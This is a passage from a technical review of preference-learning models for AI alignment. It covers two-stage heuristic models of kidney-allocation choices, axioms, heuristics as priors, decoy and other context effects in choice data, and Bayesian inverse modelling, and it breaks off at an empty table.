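A researcher who fits any one of these rules has to guess in advance which one a person uses. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that learns the shortcut from the person's choices. An editing rule first turns each attribute of each option into a score, and a fixed rule then combines the scores into a choice. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues took the idea partly from interviews about kidney allocation, in which some people considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and others counted the features in each patient's favour.

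With a_k for option a's level on attribute k, the basic version is

P(a over b) = σ(the sum over attributes k of [h_k(a_k) − h_k(b_k)]).

The function h_k is the editing rule for attribute k. If it is a straight line, the model reduces to the ordinary weighted sum. A flat line means the person ignores the attribute, and a step represents a threshold. A curve that levels off represents diminishing returns, as when the tenth extra year of life counts for less than the first.

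In the conditional version, the editing rule for one attribute can depend on the option's level on another. For instance, life years might count only for patients without dependents. This flexibility requires more data. Four attributes with three levels each make 81 possible patients. A weighted sum has four numbers to estimate, the basic two-stage model has eight, and the conditional version with one conditioning attribute has 20. Giving every possible patient a separate utility would require estimating 80.

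### Five axioms and one utility

Cousins and colleagues derive these forms from five axioms about the probabilities of choosing between pairs.

1. *Complementarity*: the order in which two options appear does not affect the chance of choosing either.
2. *Weak transitivity*: the chance of choosing a over c follows from the chances of choosing a over b and b over c, by one continuous formula that holds for all options.
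3. *Codomain span*: for every option and every probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that the first beats with exactly that probability.
4. *Noninteractive compositionality*: take an option and change two of its attributes. The chance of choosing the original over the doubly changed version follows from its chances against the two versions with a single change.
5. *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the fourth axiom holds as long as neither change touches a certain set of conditioning attributes, such as the number of dependents.

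A student who ticks the first acceptable college on a list violates complementarity, so the model cannot represent that kind of shortcut. Otherwise, complementarity is a weak restriction. If the options can be numbered, the modeller can give each one a different power of two as its score. The difference between two scores then identifies the pair, and a function of that difference can reproduce any pattern of choices that satisfies complementarity.

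The first three axioms together are much stronger. Cousins and colleagues prove that they imply an S-shaped curve σ on which leads add up:

σ⁻¹(P(a over c)) = σ⁻¹(P(a over b)) + σ⁻¹(P(b over c)).

Here σ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a lead. The curve could be logistic or normal, and the two are hard to tell apart. If A is chosen over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, then A is chosen over C 88% of the time on the logistic curve and 89% on the normal one. The curve has to be logistic only if choices among three or more options also obey Luce's choice axiom.

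For any reference option r, let h(a) = σ⁻¹(P(a over r)). By complementarity, r's lead over b is −h(b), so the equation gives P(a over b) = σ(h(a) − h(b)). The fourth axiom splits h(a) into a sum with one term per attribute, which gives the basic two-stage model. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth gives the conditional version.

Cousins and colleagues write that weak transitivity does not presuppose a single latent utility, which is true of the axiom on its own. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity because one formula covers them all: two successive 70% preferences always give a 30% chance of picking the first option over the third. Yet no set of utilities could produce them. Adding codomain span to the other two axioms makes the cycle impossible, and the function h in the resulting theorem is a latent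 utility. It gives each option one number, and choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those numbers. But codomain span, which Cousins and colleagues call a technical condition, cannot hold exactly when there are only 81 possible patients. In such a data set, the single utility is an assumption of the fitted model and doesn't follow from the axioms.

### Kidney choices, real and simulated

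Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data from two earlier studies, in which people saw 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. After discarding repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, they had about 383 choices from each of 15 people in the first study and 330 from each of 40 people in the second. They fitted the model to each person separately, training on a random 70% of that person's choices, and repeated the split 20 times. No editing rule could change direction, so more life years could not help a patient up to some point and then hurt. For the real participants, the model could also use one conditioning attribute.

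They also simulated five choosers whose rules they took from the interviews, and generated 1,000 comparisons from each. The table gives average held-out accuracy.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Additive spline model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
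| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

On real people, the two-stage model did no better than a weighted sum in the first study and one percentage point better in the second, with standard deviations of five or six points. Its four-point advantage on the simulated choosers shows that it can exploit heuristics when choosers use them. Perhaps the real participants relied on heuristics less, or the attributes had so few levels that a heuristic rarely changed the outcome. The spline model also fits a curve to each attribute, so its weaker results on real people suggest that flexible curves need constraints, and the requirement that each curve move in one direction probably helped.

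The stronger evidence for the model is the curves it produces. For participant P4 in the first study, dependents and daily alcoholic drinks mattered most, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and extra decades of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression identified the two most important attributes and the irrelevant one, but missed the jump at one dependent and the interaction between dependents and extra decades of life. A decision tree found the jump and the interaction but did not reveal that crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the tree.

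Calling P4's pattern a threshold slightly overstates the evidence. Patients had zero, one or two dependents, so the data show only that the difference between zero and one mattered more to P4 than the difference between one and two. Steeply diminishing returns would produce much the same pattern. Even if the threshold is real, it may not be a preference. P4 might believe that patients with dependents deserve the same consideration however many they have, or might have stopped counting to save effort, and the model fits the same curve in both cases.

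Researchers can check fitted curves against a simulated chooser because they know its rule. One such chooser, DM1, gives a patient one point for gaining more life years than the other, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years. It adds random noise to the difference in points and picks whichever patient the result favours. The fitted curves jumped where the rule does, between zero and one dependents and at about six years of waiting. Accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree. The noise keeps these figures low. If half the patients have dependents, half have waited long enough and life years always differ, even someone who knew DM1's exact rule would predict only about 80% of its choices.

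The model can't represent one part of DM1's rule. DM1 gives a point to whichever patient gains more life years, and no score assigned to each patient separately can reproduce that. If three patients differ only in life years, DM1 picks the first over the second 84% of the time and the second over the third 84% of the time. DM1 also picks the first over the third 84% of the time, because a bigger lead still earns only one point. A model in which leads add up would predict about 98% for the first over the third.

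Cousins and colleagues accept that they still need to test how readable their curves are to users. They consider the model unnecessary where accurate prediction is enough, as it may be for an online recommender. They think it is most useful in areas such as kidney allocation, where no correct answer exists and people have to judge the reasoning itself.

### Counting points can go in circles

The two-stage model beat logistic regression and the neural network on four of the five simulated choosers. The exception was DM5, which gives the kidney to whichever patient leads on more attributes and guesses when the count is tied.

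Tallying can produce choices that no utility explains. Take three options with three attributes each, where higher is better:

A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1), C = (1, 2, 3).

A beats B on the first and third attributes, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. A tallier therefore always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility can reproduce these choices, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. If the three pairs appear equally often and nothing else distinguishes the options, a Bradley-Terry model fits best by giving all three the same utility and predicting 50% for each pair, even though the tallier's choices are perfectly regular. The two-stage model has the same limitation whatever its editing rules, conditional or not, because it gives each option a single total.

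This is Condorcet's voting paradox with attributes in place of voters. If three options are ranked at random on each of three attributes, 12 of the 216 possible arrangements (5.6%) form a cycle. DM5 compares patients on four attributes, and the paper does not break down its errors, so cycles may explain only part of the result. Tallying also ignores the size of every lead, as DM1 does with life years, which creates the same difficulty even without a cycle.

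Tallying produces no cycles when every attribute has only two levels. The number of attributes on which A leads, minus the number on which B leads, then equals the difference between their total scores, so tallying is a weighted sum with equal weights. The two-stage model therefore perfectly fits someone who reduces each attribute to a pass or fail and then counts the passes.

The limitation may matter little in practice. Tversky reported in 1969 that some people chose in cycles. But *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and finds no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In four studies of risky choices, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that one well-known heuristic predicts. Neither result rules out cycles among people who say they count attributes. A researcher could test for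 these cycles by showing such people sets of options like A, B and C.

Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe the ideal decision process, which a person would like to follow if they had no internal or external constraints. They concede that people sometimes violate both transitivity and complementarity, and ask whether a model that forbids this matches how people decide or only an idealised version of it. The idealised version may be the better target for learning preferences. But cyclic choices are then errors that need explaining, and the current model can only treat them as noise.

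### Heuristics as very strong priors

Heuristics ignore some information, yet they often predict surprisingly well. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations, take-the-best matched or beat multiple regression at judging which city is larger. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed a data set on house prices, take-the-best predicted better than linear regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100. With little data, regression puts too much weight on chance patterns in the sample, which a rigid rule can't do.

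Parpart and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They start with a weighted sum over inputs that record only which option leads on each attribute. They assume the direction of every attribute is known, for example that a higher league position never hurts a team. The prior on each weight is then the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. If η is the standard deviation of the full curve, the mean of that half is about 0.8η. As η shrinks, the prior gets stronger and the data lose their influence, so every weight approaches 0.8η. All the weights approach zero, but the ratio between any two approaches one. Only relative weights affect which option has the higher total, so the model ends up counting the attributes on which each option leads, which is tallying.

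Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best from a second model. Ordinary regression adjusts for correlations between attributes so that it doesn't count the same information twice. The second model penalizes only this adjustment, and is the same as ordinary regression when the penalty is zero. When the penalty is infinite, each attribute's influence depends only on how well it predicts the outcome by itself. A learner who then follows the single strongest attribute is using take-the-best.

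A range of models with priors of moderate strength lies between the two ends. On each of the 20 data sets that researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression, an intermediate model predicted best. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics succeed because their rigidity resembles a sensible prior, and that ignoring information is never optimal when computation takes no time or effort. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) disputes the general claim with a theorem that a learner does best to stop early when the reliability of the evidence is uncertain enough. The theorem covers one family of probability models and, according to the paper, does not automatically extend to other heuristics or tasks.

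All of this concerns people or programs predicting facts, such as the price of a house, so it does not show that anyone's preferences give equal weight to every attribute. But Parpart and colleagues raise the possibility that heuristics fit behaviour only because they resemble a subtler strategy. In choice data, a person who seems to tally may be weighing attributes, with similar weights for each.

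A learner can also use a heuristic as a starting point without believing that people follow it. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) first fits a heuristic to the training data, then penalises each weight for its squared distance from the heuristic's weight instead of from zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues centred their prior on people's feedback in the same way. With a heavy penalty, a learner that starts from a heuristic ends up tallying or using take-the-best. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs each, models with these heuristic priors predicted reasonably well at every penalty strength, while ordinary ridge regression deteriorated when the penalty was large. Shuffled regression weights did not work as a prior, so moving the centre away from zero is not enough by itself. For a learner with a few choices from a new person, equal weights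 in the obvious directions would be an easy default. Further choices must be able to override that default, because some people will not fit it, as P4's indifference to past crimes shows.

### Telling a shortcut from a noisy weighted sum

Sometimes no amount of choice data can distinguish a weighted sum of attributes from take-the-best, which decides by the first attribute that separates the options. To turn take-the-best into a prior, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use weights that double with each step up in rank. With three yes-or-no attributes and weights of 4, 2 and 1, a lead on the first attribute outweighs any combined lead on the other two, so the weighted sum always gives the same choice as take-the-best. Weights of 9, 3 and 1 do the same for attributes with levels 0, 1 and 2. If attributes vary continuously, no finite weights are large enough, because even the smallest lead on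 the first attribute would have to outweigh the largest possible lead on the second.

A person's errors can help distinguish take-the-best from a logistic model that weighs all the attributes, even when both predict the same typical choices. A logistic model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 predicts that someone will choose the option favoured by the first attribute 99.9% of the time when the other two attributes also favour it, and 73% of the time when both oppose it. Someone who uses take-the-best and occasionally presses the wrong button errs equally often in both cases. The test requires repeated choices and an assumption about where errors come from, and it can't distinguish the models for a person who hardly ever errs.

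Options with more levels allow sharper tests. One of Birnbaum's tests is whether two changes, each too small to reverse a choice, can reverse it together. They can if the person uses a weighted sum, but not if the person decides based on one attribute and stops there. Another is whether changing an attribute that is the same in both options can reverse the choice. It can't in the basic two-stage model, because a shared level cancels out, but it can in the conditional version. For example, if one patient would gain more decades of life and the other drinks less, someone with P4's editing rules might favour the first when neither patient has dependents and the second when each has one.

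Birnbaum found that most people combined attributes and that most showed interactions between the probability of an outcome and its value. Their choices also systematically violated the prediction that one attribute takes absolute priority. This is evidence against rules that stop at the first decisive attribute, at least for risky choices, but it doesn't settle whether people use thresholds on individual attributes.

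Pooling people's choices can make heuristics look like the weighing of attributes. If 60% of a group look only at dependents and 40% look only at life years, the group splits 60 to 40 whenever the two conflict. One person who weighed both attributes slightly unequally, with some noise, could produce the same split. Cousins and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting each person separately. Separate fitting does not help when the same person starts from different attributes on different occasions, as in elimination by aspects.

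Thresholds take the most data to detect. Suppose a person assigns 1 unit of utility to a patient's first dependent, and either nothing or 0.2 to each further one. The chance that they choose a patient with six dependents over a patient with one is 50% if further dependents add nothing and 73% if each adds 0.2. For two dependents against one, the widest gap above the threshold in P4's study, the chances are 50% and 55%. Telling those two figures apart with reasonable confidence takes about 400 choices between patients who differ only in their number of dependents. After the exclusions, that study had about 383 choices of all kinds per participant.

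## Accounting for the other options on offer

A shopper torn between two toasters may settle on one of them when a third appears beside it, even if she would never buy the third. Tallying and the two-stage model of kidney choices can't represent this, because they compare two options and ignore any others. Luce's axiom rules this out, because it keeps the ratio between any two options' probabilities the same whatever else is on offer. Psychologists have named three context effects that violate the axiom: attraction, compromise and similarity.

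### Three ways a third option can matter

Suppose buyers judge toasters on quality and cheapness. Toaster A scores (8, 4), so it is good but expensive, and toaster B scores (4, 8). When the shop sells only these two, half the buyers choose each. The table gives invented shares of buyers choosing each toaster after the shop adds a third.

| Effect | Third toaster | A | B | Third | Ratio of A to B |
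|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | D = (7, 3), worse than A on both attributes | 58% | 40% | 2% | 1.45 |
| Compromise | E = (12, 0), better and dearer than A | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.50 |
| Similarity | F = (8.1, 3.9), nearly identical to A | 26% | 50% | 24% | 0.52 |

The ratio started at 1 and moves in every row, so all three effects violate Luce's axiom.

In the attraction effect, the third option is a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Adding it makes people more likely to choose A. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* by giving people choices in several product categories with and without a decoy. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, the decoy shifted choices towards the intended option in every category except lottery tickets.

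The result also contradicts a weaker principle called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one. Buyers with fixed preferences always satisfy regularity as a group, however much they differ, because a new toaster never makes any of them switch to A. A modeller therefore can't explain the attraction effect by assuming several types of buyer with fixed preferences.

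Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989, finding that people choosing between consumer products favour an option more when it lies between two extremes. A mix of different types of buyer could produce the shares in the table, but only if 18% of buyers rank toaster E first, B second and A last, even though A lies between the other two.

Amos Tversky described the similarity effect in 1972, in the work that introduced elimination by aspects, and tested it with choices among gambles and among college applicants. In this effect, a new option takes most of its share from the one it resembles, as when two similar candidates split a vote. A mixture of buyers could easily explain this effect. Half of them want quality and divide between A and F, while the other half buy B as before.

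### Does the attraction effect replicate?

The classic demonstrations describe each product with a few numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect typically disappears when people experience the product, for instance by tasting a drink, or when a picture conveys even one of the attributes, as when people are told the prices of hotel rooms but judge their quality from photos. They argue that tastes and pictures don't support the attribute-by-attribute comparison that makes a decoy look inferior. *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (2023) lists two further studies, from 2014 and 2021, that cast doubt on the scope of an effect that had once seemed large and easy to replicate. Some experiments on perception have found the effect reversed.

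In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that such failures are unsurprising, because other considerations usually matter more to a choice than a decoy does, and people may not notice that one option beats another. He maintains that the effect often appears in properly designed studies and in real markets, especially when price is one of the attributes. Huber and his co-authors also replied in 2014, listing conditions that can suppress the effect, including a strong existing preference between the two main options, trouble seeing that the decoy is worse, and a strong liking or dislike for the decoy itself.

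Researchers were studying the conditions that affect the attraction effect well before the dispute over replicating it. The timing matters because a long enough list of conditions could excuse any failed replication. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found that seven variables accounted for much of the variation in the effect's size for beer, cars and television sets. These included the buyer's knowledge of the product, involvement in the task, and how similar the decoy seemed to the option it was meant to help.

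Both sides accept that the effect depends on how people see the options. There is good reason to build it into a preference learner when people choose from a table of prices and ratings, but much less reason when they choose between films or chatbot answers, which they don't see as two columns of numbers.

### Weighing only what stands out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people comparing two options use only the features that stand out. For each pair, their model computes the variance of every feature across the two options and keeps the t features with the highest variance. With two options, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so these are simply the t features on which the options differ most. Then

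P(a over b) = σ(the sum over those t features of weight_k × difference_k).

Like the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with features, the model has one weight for each of the d features. The researcher tunes t on separate validation data and fits the weights by logistic regression on difference vectors in which the other entries are zero. Bower and Balzano also assume that a person who could rank every option at once would use all the features, and they treat that ranking as the true one.

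Like tallying, the model can produce circular choices. With a weight of 1 on each attribute, the tallier's options A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3) all have the same total. But if only the largest difference counts, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 88% of the time, whereas tallying picks the other option in each pair.

The main test used judgements of how compact American legislative districts look. In one example, people always judged district A more compact than district B. They judged B more compact than district C 67% of the time, but A more compact than C only 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should have chosen A over C at least as often as they chose A over B. Bower and Balzano trained on 5,150 comparisons covering 94 pairs of districts, with 27 features per district, and checked the resulting rankings against people's rankings of larger sets.

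On six of the seven test sets, agreement was higher than for the Bradley-Terry model with all features. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, it rose from 0.20 to 0.48 on one set and from 0.06 to 0.42 on another. On the seventh set, it fell from 0.20 to 0.14. The model gave no benefit for pairs of shoes, where people judged which looked sportier or more comfortable and the features came from a vision system. Its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the ordinary model's on all eight shoe tests.

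In simulations where the most salient feature alone decided each choice, the ordinary model's weight estimates didn't improve with more data. The salient-feature model's estimates did, but it can't estimate the weight of a feature that never stands out in the observed pairs. Like a uniform penalty, it also depends on units, since a feature recorded on a finer scale stands out more often.

### Letting the set shift the weights

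Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, keep every feature but let the choice set change the weights. Their linear context logit starts with a vector w of ordinary weights. Let m_S be the average feature vector of the options in set S, and let M be a square matrix with a row and a column for each feature. The weights that apply in set S are

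w_S = w + M m_S,

and the utility of option a is w_S · a. The softmax function turns these utilities into probabilities as usual.

The entry in row p and column q of M is how much the weight on feature p rises when the set's average of feature q rises by 1. If M is zero, the model reduces to the multinomial logit. Tomlinson and Benson assume that each option in the set shifts the weights separately, that each option's effect is smaller in larger sets, and that the effects are linear. The learner estimates w and M, which together contain d² + d numbers for d features. That is 42 numbers for six features and 756 for 27, but almost 17 million for an embedding of length 4,096.

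Return to the toasters, and suppose that M has 0.1 in each diagonal position and 0 elsewhere. With A and B on the shelf, the average is (6, 6), and the buyer gives quality and cheapness a weight of 0.5 each. Both toasters then have a utility of 6. Adding the decoy D = (7, 3) moves the average to (6.33, 5), so the weights become

quality: 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.533, cheapness: 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

The utilities are now 5.87 for A, 5.33 for B, and 4.93 for D. Among buyers who take A or B, 63% take A.

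With D included, A's share is 50.5%, B's 29.6% and D's 19.9%. The direction is right, but a fifth of buyers is far too many for a toaster that is worse than A in every respect. D's share is this large because the logistic formula gives every option some chance and D's utility is not far below the others'.

A plain multinomial logit fitted to many choices from this set will give quality a weight of 0.533 and cheapness a weight of 0.4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the picks of A or B will also give quality more weight. But the buyer doesn't favor quality when the decoy is absent. She would be indifferent between (9, 3) and (3, 9), while the plain logit predicts that she takes the high-quality toaster 69% of the time. The researcher could have avoided this error by using a second decoy, (3, 7), in half the choices. It is worse than B on both attributes and shifts the weights equally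 far in the other direction, so a plain fit to the combined data gives quality and cheapness equal weight.

The balanced weights of 0.5 also depend on context, since they apply when the average toaster scores 6 on both attributes. Tomlinson and Benson rescale each feature to have an average of zero across their data, so that w describes choices from a typical set. This convention is reasonable, but we can't establish from choice data that people's choices from a typical set reflect what they really want.

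### When the set depends on the chooser

Tomlinson and Benson fitted the linear context logit to seven data sets of choices between products or districts and to 13 records of how social networks grow. It fitted significantly better than the multinomial logit in four of the seven and in all 13 networks. It predicted held-out choices significantly better in only two of the seven, hotel bookings and hypothetical alternative-fuel cars, and in nine of the networks. Tomlinson and Benson measured prediction by the chosen option's place in the model's ranking, from 0 for first to 1 for last. The average improved from 0.294 to 0.266 for cars and from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotels.

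In the car data, people placed a higher value on trucks when more of the vehicles on offer were trucks, and the same was true of vans and station wagons. These effects were so strong that Tomlinson and Benson looked up the original description of the survey and found that its designers had matched the vehicles on offer to the one each household said it planned to buy next. People who wanted trucks saw more trucks, so their preferences had shaped the choice sets. Hotel search results can similarly depend on the customer. In the two product data sets where predictions improved, the estimated context effects may therefore not be context effects.

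The cleanest evidence comes from a Japanese sushi survey that gave each person a random ten of 100 kinds. People who saw more oily sushi were more averse to oiliness. Because the kinds were assigned at random, the options people saw plausibly caused this difference, which resembles the similarity effect. But accounting for the other options did not improve predictions of which sushi people liked best.

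The diagonal of M controls how an attribute's average affects its own weight. Tomlinson and Benson regard positive entries as consistent with the attraction effect and negative ones as consistent with the similarity effect, which makes it hard to model anyone who shows both. With diagonal entries of 0.1, adding an exact copy of A to the shelf makes buyers favour A over B by 63% to 37%, whereas the similarity effect requires them to favour B.

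The compromise effect is even harder for the model to capture. Within any one set, the model is an ordinary weighted sum, so an option exactly halfway between two others always has the average of their utilities and can never be the single favourite, whatever the values in M. If E = (12, 0) joins A and B, A lies exactly halfway between B and E, but the toaster model gives A only a 16% chance of being chosen and E an 80% chance. Tomlinson and Benson leave to future work effects like this one, which depend on how several options relate to each other.

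### A separate effect for every pair of options

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do without features. In their context-dependent model, u(x, z) is the amount that the presence of option z adds to or takes from the utility of option x. The utility of x in set S is

U(x, S) = the sum of u(x, z) over every other option z in S,

and the softmax function again gives the probabilities.

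The only assumption about context is that these effects add up, so the combined effect of B and D on A is the sum of their separate effects. The learner estimates an effect for every ordered pair of options, which takes n(n − 1) − 1 parameters for n options, or five for the three toasters. Setting u(A, D) to 0.53 and u(A, B), u(B, A) and u(B, D) to zero splits choices between A and B evenly without the decoy and 63% to 37% with it. Because the effects need not follow from the toasters' positions, the model can also represent a compromise effect.

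This freedom requires more parameters as the number of options grows, and with 120 options the full model has 14,279. Seshadri and colleagues therefore offer a smaller version, in which each option has one vector of length r for how it responds to other options and another for how it affects them. The effect u(x, z) is the dot product of x's response vector and z's effect vector. This version needs 2nr parameters for n options, or 480 for 120 options with r = 2. Neither version can predict choices involving an option absent from the training data.

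Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never determine the model's parameters. For example, if a researcher only sees people choose from {A, B, D}, the data are compatible with any probability of choosing A over B when only those two are offered. Choices from every pair and every triple are enough to determine the parameters, as long as there are more than three options in all.

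The model can be used to test Luce's axiom because the multinomial logit, which satisfies the axiom, is a special case of the model. The researcher fits both and checks whether the additional parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected the axiom slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. An alternative test that gave every option a separate utility in every set rejected the axiom far too often unless there was a lot of data.

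Seshadri and colleagues applied the context-dependent model to 5,029 choices of how to commute in the San Francisco Bay Area and 3,157 choices of how to travel to a shopping centre. Their test clearly rejected Luce's axiom, and the model predicted held-out choices better than both the multinomial logit and a mixture of several types of traveller. Outperforming the mixture is stronger evidence than outperforming the logit alone, because mixtures can also violate the axiom. But each traveller chose from whatever transport was available to them, and people who can't drive to work may differ from drivers in other ways too. This is the same problem as with the truck buyers.

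In a third data set, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The context-dependent model did much better than the other models. This confirms that it can capture strong dependence on the set, but it is only weak evidence about preferences because the task depends on context by design. For example, a mountain is the odd one out beside two beaches, but not beside another mountain and a beach.

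### Reference points and losses

Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, take two ideas from behavioural economics. People judge an option against a reference point, and falling short of it bothers them more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases them. The second idea is loss aversion. The utility of option a in set S is

g(a, S) = the sum over i from 1 to ℓ of v_i(S) × μ(f_i(a) − r_i(S)).

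Each f_i is a score for the option, a weighted sum of its features. The reference point r_i(S) depends on the set, and the weight v_i(S) can too. The function μ makes losses count for more than gains.

For the toasters, let the two scores be quality and cheapness, with fixed weights of 0.5. The reference point is the set's average, and losses count double. With only A and B present, the average is (6, 6). Each toaster is 2 above the reference on one attribute and 2 below it on the other, so they tie. The decoy moves the reference to (6.33, 5):

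g(A) = 0.5 × (1.67 − 2 × 1) = −0.17

g(B) = 0.5 × (3 − 2 × 2.33) = −0.83

A now beats B by 66% to 34%. The linear context logit gave nearly the same result by changing how much the buyer cares about quality. Here she cares as much as before, but B's poor quality has become a bigger loss. Data from this set alone could hardly separate the two explanations, but the models predict very different choices when E joins A and B instead. A is then exactly at the new reference point and involves no loss, so it gets 79% of choices, compared with 16% in the linear context logit.

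Rosenfeld and colleagues fix the general form but let the data determine most of its content. Two small neural networks compute the reference points and the set-dependent weights, and the learner trains them together with the scores. The main experiments used 24 scores (ℓ = 24), so the scores alone need at least 24 weights per feature. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first four scores. The experiments used logs of flight bookings, hotel reservations and news recommendations, with 10,000 examples in each trial. The table gives the percentage of choices for which each method ranked the chosen option first.

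| Method | Flights | Hotels | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-dependent aggregation | 45.4 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Multinomial logit | 38.4 | 30.1 | 37.7 |
| SVMRank, which also scores each option separately | 40.3 | 31.3 | 37.7 |
| Deep Sets, a general neural network for sets | 40.4 | 29.9 | 37.5 |

The seven-point gain over the multinomial logit on flights is substantial, but the gains over SVMRank on hotels and over the logit on news are within the margin of error. Deep Sets can in principle represent the same dependence on context, but it was less accurate in all three cases. This supports the view that behavioural structure helps a learner with limited data.

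It is less clear which part of that structure helps. Models with only set-dependent weights or only a reference point were about 40% accurate on flights, no better than SVMRank. In the combined model, Rosenfeld and colleagues also replaced the subtraction f_i(a) − r_i(S) with a product of two learned vectors. The flight result therefore supports a flexible model loosely based on reference points, but it is much weaker evidence that travellers are averse to losses.

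### When to model the set

All four models are from 2019 and 2020. A later paper by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, derives context effects from a simulated chooser who perceives the options imperfectly. It compares this approach with the salient-feature model and the linear context logit on human choices. Whether to use any of these models depends mostly on the data.

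If the menu never changes, the researcher usually doesn't need to account for the other options. A plain logit fitted to choices from {A, B, D} correctly predicts further choices from {A, B, D}. Problems arise when someone uses its weights to predict choices from other sets or to describe what buyers value.

Context models are most useful when people choose from three or more options and the same options recur in different sets. The learner can then compare how often people choose A over B with and without the decoy D. With d attributes, the linear context logit needs at least d + 1 sets whose averages differ in enough directions, so toasters with two attributes require three sets. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 63% from 50% at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 220 picks of A or B with the decoy present and as many without it. Few individuals will provide that many, so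 the estimate has to come from pooled data, which requires assuming that people respond to context in similar ways.

A visible decoy is another good reason to account for the other options. Subscription plans and electronics often come in tables where a customer can see at a glance that one option is worse than another in every way. If the researcher controls the option sets, removing decoys or including one for each competing option is simpler than estimating their effect afterwards. Assigning the sets at random is even more valuable because it prevents the mistake that is easy to make with the truck data. If that is impossible, the researcher should at least find out how each person came to see those options.

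### Pairs are not exempt

Even when people choose between only two options, with no third to act as a decoy, the weights they use can change from one pair to the next, as the district comparisons suggest. Seshadri and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people imagined buying an item and learning that a shop 20 minutes away sold it for $5 less. More people were willing to make the trip for a $10 item than for a $120 one. A fixed weighted sum would predict the same choices for both items, because the difference vector, $5 against 20 minutes, is the same.

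Choices between pairs may not reveal whether the context changed the weights or the person's utility was curved all along. In the linear context logit, the margin between two options is

(w + M(a + b)/2) · (a − b).

If M is symmetric, meaning that feature p affects the weight on q exactly as much as q affects the weight on p, this equals h(a) − h(b), where

h(a) = w · a + ½ a · Ma.

That is a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed utility h, in which the value of an attribute rises faster or slower at higher levels. Because the matrix in the toaster example is symmetric, a buyer whose weights shift with the set chooses between pairs with the same probabilities as a buyer with a fixed utility who ignores context. Only choices from larger sets can distinguish the two. When D is added to A and B, the buyer with the fixed utility still splits evenly between A and B, while the buyer whose weights shift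 favours A by 63% to 37%.

A data set of pairs may also have been built from choices among more than two options. If people chose from {A, B, D}, where D is the decoy, and a researcher stored each choice of A as "A over B" and "A over D", the records of A against B still reflect D's influence but no longer show that D was on offer. The same happens when people rank several answers on one screen and the software splits the ranking into pairs. In the district data, 20 pairs appeared both as separate comparisons and within larger rankings, and for four of them the majority preference was reversed between the two formats. A data set should therefore record everything that was on the screen, even if the model will be trained on pairs.

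## Simulating the chooser and inferring preferences from the simulation

The linear context logit learns from data how the other options on offer shift a person's weights, but it gives no account of why they would. A researcher can instead write down, step by step, how someone with given preferences reaches a choice, mistakes included, and then look for the preferences that make the observed choices likely. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the step from preferences to choices a forward model and the step back an inverse model. Bayes' rule connects the two:

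P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences).

The forward model gives P(choice | preferences), and P(preferences) is the prior. The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Jern and Kemp's *Decision factors that support preference learning* gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. Suppose a cheese sandwich and a cookie are each worth 1 to her. The eggplant sandwich is worth 3 if she loves eggplant and 1 if she doesn't, and we initially consider the two equally likely. She chooses between two boxes by the usual logistic rule.

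| Alice's box | The other box | Chance of her choice if she loves eggplant | Chance if she doesn't | Probability that she loves eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
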